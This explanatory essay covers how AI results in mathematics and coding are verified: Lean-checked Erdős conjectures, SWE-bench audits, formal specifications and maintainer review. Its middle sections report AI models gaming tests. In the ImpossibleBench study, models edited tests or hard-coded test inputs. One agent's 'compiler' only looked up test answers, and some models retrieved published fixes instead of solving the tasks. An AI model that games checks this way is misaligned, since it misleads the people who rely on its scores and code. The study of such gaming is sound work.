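The program can check whether a matrix is correct, but not who deserves credit for it. The Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. Epoch marked the problem as solved by AI, but only provisionally, in case the people turn out to have supplied the main ideas. Epoch initially counted the M23 solution by Huang and colleagues as human, although they had worked with AI and one of them said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI's help, and applied it to several of them.

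Epoch does not publish percentage scores for Open Problems. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch retires the problem. The benchmark shows which kinds of problem AI can solve, but it cannot rank two models released months apart.

### Conjectures written in Lean

Formal proof also allows problems whose answers are not concrete objects. Any conjecture that someone can state in Lean is eligible, and a model can settle it by proving either the conjecture or its negation.

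Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of such statements. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, count 7,559 of them, including 1,642 open problems and 2,923 solved ones. Most of the rest are small tests of the definitions.

The statements are hard to get right when nobody has a proof, and contributors have corrected 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. AI provers help find such errors by regularly trying to prove and disprove every statement in the collection. When a prover succeeds, a person inspects the result, which usually exposes a faulty statement.

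Errors in the statements still get through. Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed set of 100 statements that were not open problems and found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. These errors were therefore more likely to deny a model credit than to give it credit it had not earned.

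Problems can also be labelled open by mistake. In another fixed set of 100 problems, all initially labelled open, 17 are now classed as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs and one followed from a related result, but the other three were already settled in the literature when they were labelled open. A model could have learned those three answers in training.

Writing the statements in advance also spares readers from having to trust a statement that the solver wrote for itself. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, for example, the theorem in its Lean code was this collection's statement with only technical changes.

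### FrontierMath Erdős

Paul Erdős was famous for posing hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Some are central to a whole field, and others had been forgotten and turned out to be easy. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought were hardest and most interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

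Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has Lean, Mathlib and algebra software but no internet access, so Epoch provides an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A proof counts if it passes Comparator's check.

Epoch tested five models. GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

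Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, that do not count towards its score. The table combines all the attempts. A graph here is a network of points joined by lines, and colouring it means giving joined points different colours.

| Problem | Erdős's conjecture or question, in simplified form | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
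| 1 | Sets whose sums are all different can beat the powers of two by only a limited factor | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colours even if its finite parts are extremely close to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers have far more than log n prime factors between them | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
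| 548 | A graph with enough lines contains every tree (a graph without loops) of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how fast graphs can grow while avoiding some two-colourable pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts suggest that GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models wasn't luck, though a lead of two problems easily could be. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. But the score does depend on the budget. GPT-6 Astra also disproved the first conjecture during the official run, but that attempt didn't count because it cost $405.

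The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Many of these solutions came from the 722 papers that OpenAI released that month. A model would not necessarily score 25% now, because the 17 include solutions found by anyone, with any amount of help and computing power, while the score measures what one model can do alone for $300.

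### Checking programs or formal proofs?

Adamczewski and Bloom's main objection to purpose-built checking programs is that most open problems lack a generator–verifier gap that a program can exploit. These problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to submit to such a program.

One example is the first Erdős problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that, however many numbers a set contains, its largest member can be smaller than that of the same number of powers of two by only a limited factor. GPT-6 Astra proved that this factor has no limit.

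A program can check a single set, but that set improves on the powers of two by only a fixed factor, so it cannot refute the conjecture. GPT-6 Astra's proof, in its present form, also does not establish how large a set must be to achieve a given improvement. The discovery would not have counted on a benchmark that required a set as the answer.

Adamczewski and Bloom also object that passing a program's check may be only evidence, not proof, that each program is new code with its own possible mistakes, and that a program cannot reward a proof that the object doesn't exist. The first objection is only partly fair, since an accepted Hadamard matrix is as conclusive as any proof. The point about new code is stronger, given the two problems that Epoch had to remove. But relying on one kernel is also risky, because a single bug in it could affect all 68 conjectures.

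Formal proofs also have limits, which Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge. A conjecture is eligible only if it can be stated using Mathlib's definitions, perhaps with a few short additions. The score also depends on skill at formalizing mathematics as well as skill at mathematics itself. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, the written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI explains that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. A model that found such an argument on this benchmark could run out of money while formalizing it, and would then score the same as a model that found no argument.

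Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that the benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem. Mathematicians would often regard such a result as the last word on the conjecture, since it shows that a proof is out of reach for now.

Epoch had considered and rejected Lean when it designed Open Problems. In January 2026 it gave three reasons: Mathlib lacked the foundations of many fields, a solution might need concepts that nobody had formalized even if the problem statement did not, and Lean might have obscure bugs that models could exploit. The kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture came to light that July, which showed that the last worry was reasonable. The first two have become less serious as AI has become better at formalizing, though a missing theorem can still cause a lot of extra work, as it did for the unit distance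 proof.

Bloom helped build both benchmarks and considers them complementary. In his commentary on Open Problems, he wrote that formalizing an argument is often much harder than finding one that seems to work. He wanted to see what AI could do without having to formalize its arguments.

### An exotic sphere

One of the Open Problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be paired off so that the pairing is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some pairing is also smooth in both directions. Not every continuous pairing is smooth in both directions. For example, the function y = x³ pairs the number line with itself, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical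 tangent at zero.

A disproof needs an "exotic" sphere, which has the same topology as the ordinary sphere but no smooth pairing with it. Trying pairings one at a time can't prove that no smooth one exists, because there are infinitely many. Mathematicians usually look for an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, and show that it differs between the two spheres.

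In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers by an internal model and a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof, which has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms. The formal theorem covers a single exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it does not cover the papers' broader claims, such as the existence of infinitely many.

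The lead paper takes a different route from the Lean proof, using an invariant that Kim Morrison developed with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a public project to formalize this route.

When Epoch chose the problem, mathematicians disagreed about whether a solution existed. The Lean proof shows that an exotic sphere exists, and Lean's kernel could verify the proof without a program written for the problem. But Epoch's program can check only submissions in the exact format the prompt requires.

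### Solving problems and finding them

In both kinds of benchmark, as with FrontierMath's original problems, a person has already chosen the question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems, and that their benchmark tests only the ability to answer questions. A hard conjecture does test part of the skill of posing them, because a long proof depends on intermediate results that the model has to think of. Litt, whom they quote, often finds it much harder to discover the crucial lemmas in his research than to prove them. But a model that finds the right lemmas has still been given the conjecture to prove. Litt describes his research as a search for the most basic situation that mathematicians do not understand, with solving problems secondary. Neither a checking program nor a kernel can grade that search, because its result is a question.

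## How much do software tests prove about a program?

An Erdős conjecture states exactly what a solver has to prove. Few programs come with such an exact statement of what they should do, so programmers mostly check them by running them on examples. A program that passes may still give wrong results on inputs nobody tried.

### From grammar to proof

This short Python function is supposed to tell whether a year is a leap year:

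```
def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:
    return year % 4 == 0
```

`year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4, so the function returns true whenever the year divides by 4. Programmers have five main ways to check such code, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it rules out | A mistake it would catch here |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Text that breaks the grammar of the programming language | A missing bracket |
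| It compiles | Code that the computer cannot translate into instructions | A misspelt name, such as `yaer` |
| Its types match | Values of the wrong kind | Returning the text "yes" instead of true or false |
| It passes unit tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Calling 2023 a leap year |
| A proof shows that it meets a specification | Any behaviour that breaks the specification, on any input | Calling 1900 a leap year |

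The checks overlap in practice. Many compilers also check types, while Python notices a misspelt name only when it runs that line.

The function passes the first three checks. Suppose its author then tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and it correctly returns false, true and true. It still wrongly returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The test on 2000 doesn't show whether the function applies this rule, although it may seem to, because a function that ignores the rule also gets 2000 right.

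More tests might not reveal the mistake. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, and the function is wrong on three years in each cycle. If the author tested 100 years at random, the chance of missing all the wrong ones would be (397/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. Someone who knows the calendar would try 1900 straight away, so the choice of tests matters more than their number.

A computer can sometimes test every input. For example, it can run through all the years up to 9999 in a moment, as long as someone supplies the right answers. But a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

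### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves as required. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do when they run, such as "gives the right answer for every year", as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

The reason goes back to Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for leap-year functions and wanted to know whether some program P stops. They could write a function that first runs P, discards the result, and then correctly computes whether a year is a leap year. This function is correct if P stops but never returns an answer if P runs forever. Checking it would therefore show whether P stops, so no algorithm can be a perfect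 checker.

Every automatic checker must therefore make mistakes, leave some cases undecided or refuse some good programs. A type checker, for example, may reject a function because one line returns text instead of true or false, even if the program can never reach that line. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct.

### Why half-finished code is hard to check

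A valid step in a proof adds a statement that follows from earlier ones. The statement stays true whatever the author writes next, so a checker such as Lean can accept it immediately. An edit made halfway through a coding task can't be confirmed in the same way. If a programmer renames `is_leap` to `is_leap_year` in the file that defines it, the program is broken until every other file uses the new name, even though the edit may be correct. Another edit may pass every test but cause a bug later, when someone changes a different part of the program.

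A plan can also be bad even if every step is valid. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that Lean checks each step, but the problems caused by a missing lemma may appear only many steps later. However, unlike a useless proof step, which does not harm the conclusion, a useless edit stays in the program and can break it.

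Parts that work separately may also fail together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from writing a program that reads a common data format to writing an entire operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query.

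Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. Among those with more than 25,000 lines it was 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong, because an honest programmer can also write parts that don't work together. One agent did, however, write a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the test inputs in a table.

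### How SWE-bench scores a fix

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature, that a human programmer has already dealt with. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the scoring:

1. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the human fix. It does not see the tests.
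2. It edits the code. The set of changes is called a patch.
3. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. These must start passing.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix. These must keep passing.

The patch counts as a solution only if it passes all the tests. For example, if the issue is that `is_leap` gives the wrong answer for 1900, a test on 1900 must start passing, and the tests on 2023, 2024 and 2000 must keep passing.

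This is a sensible design, but the projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix. The tests can therefore reject a good patch that works differently or accept a bad one that the developers didn't anticipate. The benchmark also runs only the test files that the human fix changed, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes, so it can miss damage elsewhere.

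OpenAI found that many of the original tasks were unfair. One task was based on an issue about a function that ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning worded exactly like the one in the human fix, although the issue didn't mention a warning.

In 2024 the company had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. It discarded a task if any reviewer reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

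### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best scores had passed 80% but were rising slowly. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the human fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue. A solution that gave the function another name failed before the tests had even run.
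- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the task had not requested. One human fix had dealt with three separate issues. The model saw only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.
- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

These flaws all tend to cause false rejections. Contamination can have the opposite effect, because a model that has memorized the human fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

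To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced text from the issue and the exact code of the fix when given only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

### Why Epoch's estimate was lower

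Eight months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. Brand and Denain identified 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be invalid. Applying the rate to problems that only one or two of the systems had solved as well raised the estimate to 10%.

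Epoch's 5–10% is a share of the whole benchmark, while OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of the problems that a model often failed, which explains most of the difference. OpenAI's engineers found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

That is still well above Epoch's upper figure, even assuming that none of the other 362 tasks is flawed. Brand and Denain had also judged strictly, to get an upper bound. OpenAI examined more problems and used more reviewers, which may explain why it found more flaws. Epoch's method also assumed that a problem is sound if most systems solve it, and contamination makes that doubtful. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the 5–10% estimate.

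### The benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34%). Some tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Others had instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, or tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after these reviews.

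| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks that reviewers examined | Flawed tasks found | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | SWE-bench Verified | 40 that the top five systems all failed | 14 | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | About 82 | At least 16% |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |

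The replacement may therefore have had more broken tasks than the benchmark it replaced. The tasks in both came from the history of real projects, where developers discuss an issue at length and the original report doesn't need to be complete. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Reviewing problems that models fail is a good way to find false rejections, but researchers have to look at the patches that pass to find false acceptances. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The 30 top-ranked systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

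In one task, the software had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The human-written fix converted the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

Stronger tests can be wrong too. Before publishing their results, Yu and colleagues found that some of their new tests contained details copied from the human fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), this affected 53 of the 500 tasks, and they revised or removed those tests. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be valid.

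Tests written to block wrong patches can easily reject correct ones too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), an AI model wrote such tests for a few SWE-bench tasks, and 62% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the human fix. Running a new test on a known correct solution catches this mistake with little effort, but it cannot show that the test accepts other correct solutions.

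SWE-bench Pro has the same difficulty. Rajan reports that its maintainers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks for a second version, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan then had an AI model look for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 of the remaining tasks, and it still found them for 23. Other AI models judged which patches were wrong, so the figure is approximate.

If a task accepts a wrong patch, that doesn't mean models normally submit one. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong. But another audit that Rajan cites rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and used different standards of proof, and Rajan describes the lower figure as a minimum. The results differ so much that nobody can yet say with much confidence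 how often a passing patch is wrong.

False rejections lower a score and false acceptances raise it. A score of 80% could therefore be roughly right by luck even if the tests misjudged many individual tasks.

### Passing tests by defeating their purpose

Some models write code to pass the tests rather than to do what the tests are meant to check. In the leap-year example, the simplest such code is a function that returns true for 2024 and 2000 and false for every other year. It passes all three tests but wrongly returns false for 2028.

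It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a passing score looks the same whether or not the model cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by changing tests so that they contradicted the instructions. A test might require the answer 3 when the instructions implied 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and report faulty tests, so any model that passed an altered test had cheated.

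GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one impossible version of SWE-bench and 54% in another. It passed only 2.9% in an impossible version of LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test inputs. The percentages don't show how often current models cheat on normal benchmarks, because the models tested are now old and an impossible task encourages cheating more than an ordinary one does.

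The set-up greatly affected how often models cheated. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks, giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer learn from failed tests.

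SWE-bench already hides its tests, but its solutions are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an analysis by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The analysis found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor removed the project's later history and restricted internet access. Epoch AI takes both precautions when it runs SWE-bench Verified, but they can't stop a model from using solutions it remembers from training.

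Looking up a published fix is sensible in ordinary work, but it is a problem when the score is meant to show that the model can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet. Developers also use tests as rewards in training, where a weak test can teach a model to take shortcuts.

### Programs with proofs

A formal proof avoids the main weakness of tests because it covers every input. It requires a formal specification, which states what the program may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its output. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications for testing models on vericoding, which means writing both a program and a proof that it meets a specification. Models succeeded on 27% of the tasks they attempted in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Verus and Dafny are verification tools that find many proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves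 most of them to whoever writes the proof.

Scores have since risen quickly. VERINA is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In its original 2025 tests, the best model proved only 4.9% of the programs correct in one attempt. By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues had built a system around Claude Fable 5 that settled all 189. On CLEVER, a similar benchmark, it settled 113 of the 143 tasks that still worked in a newer version of Lean.

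A task counts as "settled" even if the proof shows that the program does not meet its specification. An earlier system from the company Harmonic settled 183 of the VERINA tasks, but 23 of those results were disproofs, in which the benchmark's own program and specification did not match.

Ganguly and colleagues also created a harder test from programs in Rust, a language widely used where speed and safety matter. Their software translated the programs into Lean and kept the limits of real computers, so a proof has to show, for example, that no addition exceeds the maximum size of a 32-bit number. The system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with half an hour for each. AI wrote the specifications, so some of the unproved ones may be false rather than too hard to prove.

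### Getting the specification right

A proof is only as useful as the specification. Here is the faulty leap-year function again, this time in Lean, with a proof that it is "correct":

```
def isLeap (year : Nat) : Bool := year % 4 == 0

theorem isLeap_correct (year : Nat) :
    isLeap year = true ↔ year % 4 = 0 := by
  simp [isLeap]
```

The theorem is that the function returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 4. The function does this for every year, including 1900, and Lean accepts the proof. The author has made the same mistake in the specification as in the program. A test on 1900 would have revealed the mistake if the person who wrote the test knew the right answer.

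Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that such mistakes are common even when experts write the specifications. They used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems. For each problem, the model being tested first turns an English description into a formal specification and proves that it is equivalent to the benchmark's own. The model then writes a program and proves that it meets the benchmark's specification.

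The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 of these, the main problem was expressing the idea in Lean. Fifteen specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". For example, if a leap-year function has to be right only for years after 1582, its specification should be "if the year is after 1582, then the answer is right". Written as "the year is after 1582 and the answer is right", the specification is false for 1500 whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it.

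Other errors made a specification too weak. For example, if a specification for sorting names requires alphabetical order but not that the output contain the original names, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues also found a handful of specifications that allowed trivial solutions. Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't reliably expose such mistakes. The three systems in the CLEVER audit proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications.

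Defects in the specifications also hid how much the models could do. By CLEVER's own standard, the best system completed 59 of the 161 problems, compared with 1 in the original study. On the 78 problems with sound references and no other fatal defects, the best system wrote programs and proved them correct 92.3% of the time. One of the defective problems can't be solved without settling the Collatz conjecture. Another 13 had ambiguous descriptions, and CLEVER rejected specifications that followed a reasonable reading other than its own.

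Comparing two formal specifications therefore doesn't show whether either one captures what the user wants. Sosso and colleagues recommend testing specifications on examples and having AI models check them for ambiguities before using them for scoring. Both are good ideas, but they rely on the tests and model judges that formal proof was supposed to replace.

A correct specification may still leave out something important. VERINA's specifications set no limit on running time, and *P³*, a study of AI-written programs with proofs, found that models sometimes met them with programs too slow to be practical (*P³*, 2026). Running time could double with each extra item of input, so a program proved correct might take longer than a human lifetime to finish. A specification can limit running time, but it is much harder to specify formally that code should be clear enough for a project's maintainers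 to accept.

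## Would code that passes its tests be accepted?

Here are two ways to repair the leap-year function that got 1900 wrong:

```
def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:
    return calendar.isleap(year)
```

```
def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:
    x = year % 400
    if x == 100 or x == 200 or x == 300:
        return False
    return x % 4 == 0
```

Both versions give the right answer for every year, so no test of their results can distinguish them. Most programmers would still prefer the first, which calls a function from Python's standard library. Anyone who reads the second has to work out what is special about 100, 200 and 300, and the project is left with its own copy of a rule that Python's developers already maintain.

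In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, but the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. They have to maintain the code afterwards, so they want it to be readable, to reuse what the project already has and to follow its conventions. They also want a change to leave unrelated code alone, break nothing that used to work and include its own tests.

Tests capture little of this, because they check only what the code does when it runs. Programs called linters can enforce mechanical rules, such as a maximum line length, but they can't check whether a new function suits the way the project is organised. The problems with a poor design often appear only when somebody needs to change the code again. Even "breaks nothing" is only partly testable, since no project's tests cover everything.

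### METR's review of 296 changes

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much difference these requirements make. Four maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They were written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

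The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR then compared their decisions with the benchmark's automatic scores, counting any change that had failed the tests as a failure.

After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. The models had passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, so the maintainers would have declined to merge more than four in ten of the passing changes. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

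#### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers can disagree about a change, and the same maintainer may be stricter on some days than others. To measure this, METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score would be 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

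The division assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes because of taste or chance as often as they reject good human ones. The 68% also comes from only 47 human-written changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the model in the example anywhere from 63% down to 43%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some changes that their own project had merged, which would make the 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

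A looser standard gave much the same result, however. METR asked the maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change that reached 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. So minor final objections do not explain the whole gap.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest is more demanding or just had a stricter reviewer.

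The study also assumes that the tests never reject a good change. The maintainers checked 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and OpenAI's audit found flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, mostly the kinds that make tests reject good changes, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

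#### Why the maintainers rejected changes

Some of the rejected changes did not properly solve the problem in the issue. Others solved it but broke something else. Both kinds were false acceptances that better tests might have caught. A third group worked but had poor code quality, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes shifted as models improved. They accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

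METR told the maintainers not to hold missing tests against a change, which favoured the models. A bigger disadvantage was that each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises the code. METR therefore does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. A headline like The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* is easy to misread as a limit on what AI can do.

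The result is also a year out of date, and the study can't show whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. METR found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, which would suggest a widening gap. But the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

The choice of verifier greatly affects forecasts of AI progress. A common measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

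METR had already compared automatic scoring with a "holistic" review in August 2025, and found that reviewers would often not have accepted working code. That comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. A long change gives a reviewer more to object to, so the gap between working code and acceptable code could well be wider on large tasks than on the small fixes that make up most of SWE-bench Verified.

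### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grade

METR's method requires maintainers to read every new change, which is too slow and expensive for a benchmark used to test many models. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers write down their standards once so that programs and a model judge can apply them. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models.

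Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately short, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would. FrontierCode then checks the change in several ways:

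| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | It runs tests; on complex tasks a model first adapts them to the agent's code | The adapted tests may no longer catch a mistake |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code meets the project's formatting rules | It runs the project's own tests and linters | They miss damage to untested parts |
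| The agent's new tests are useful | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail | They may fail for an irrelevant reason |
| The change touches only what it needs to | It limits the files and lines that may change, sometimes with a model judge | A good solution may need an unexpected file |
| The code is clear and fits the project | A model judge applies the maintainer's written criteria | The judge may misread the code, or the criteria may reflect one person's taste |

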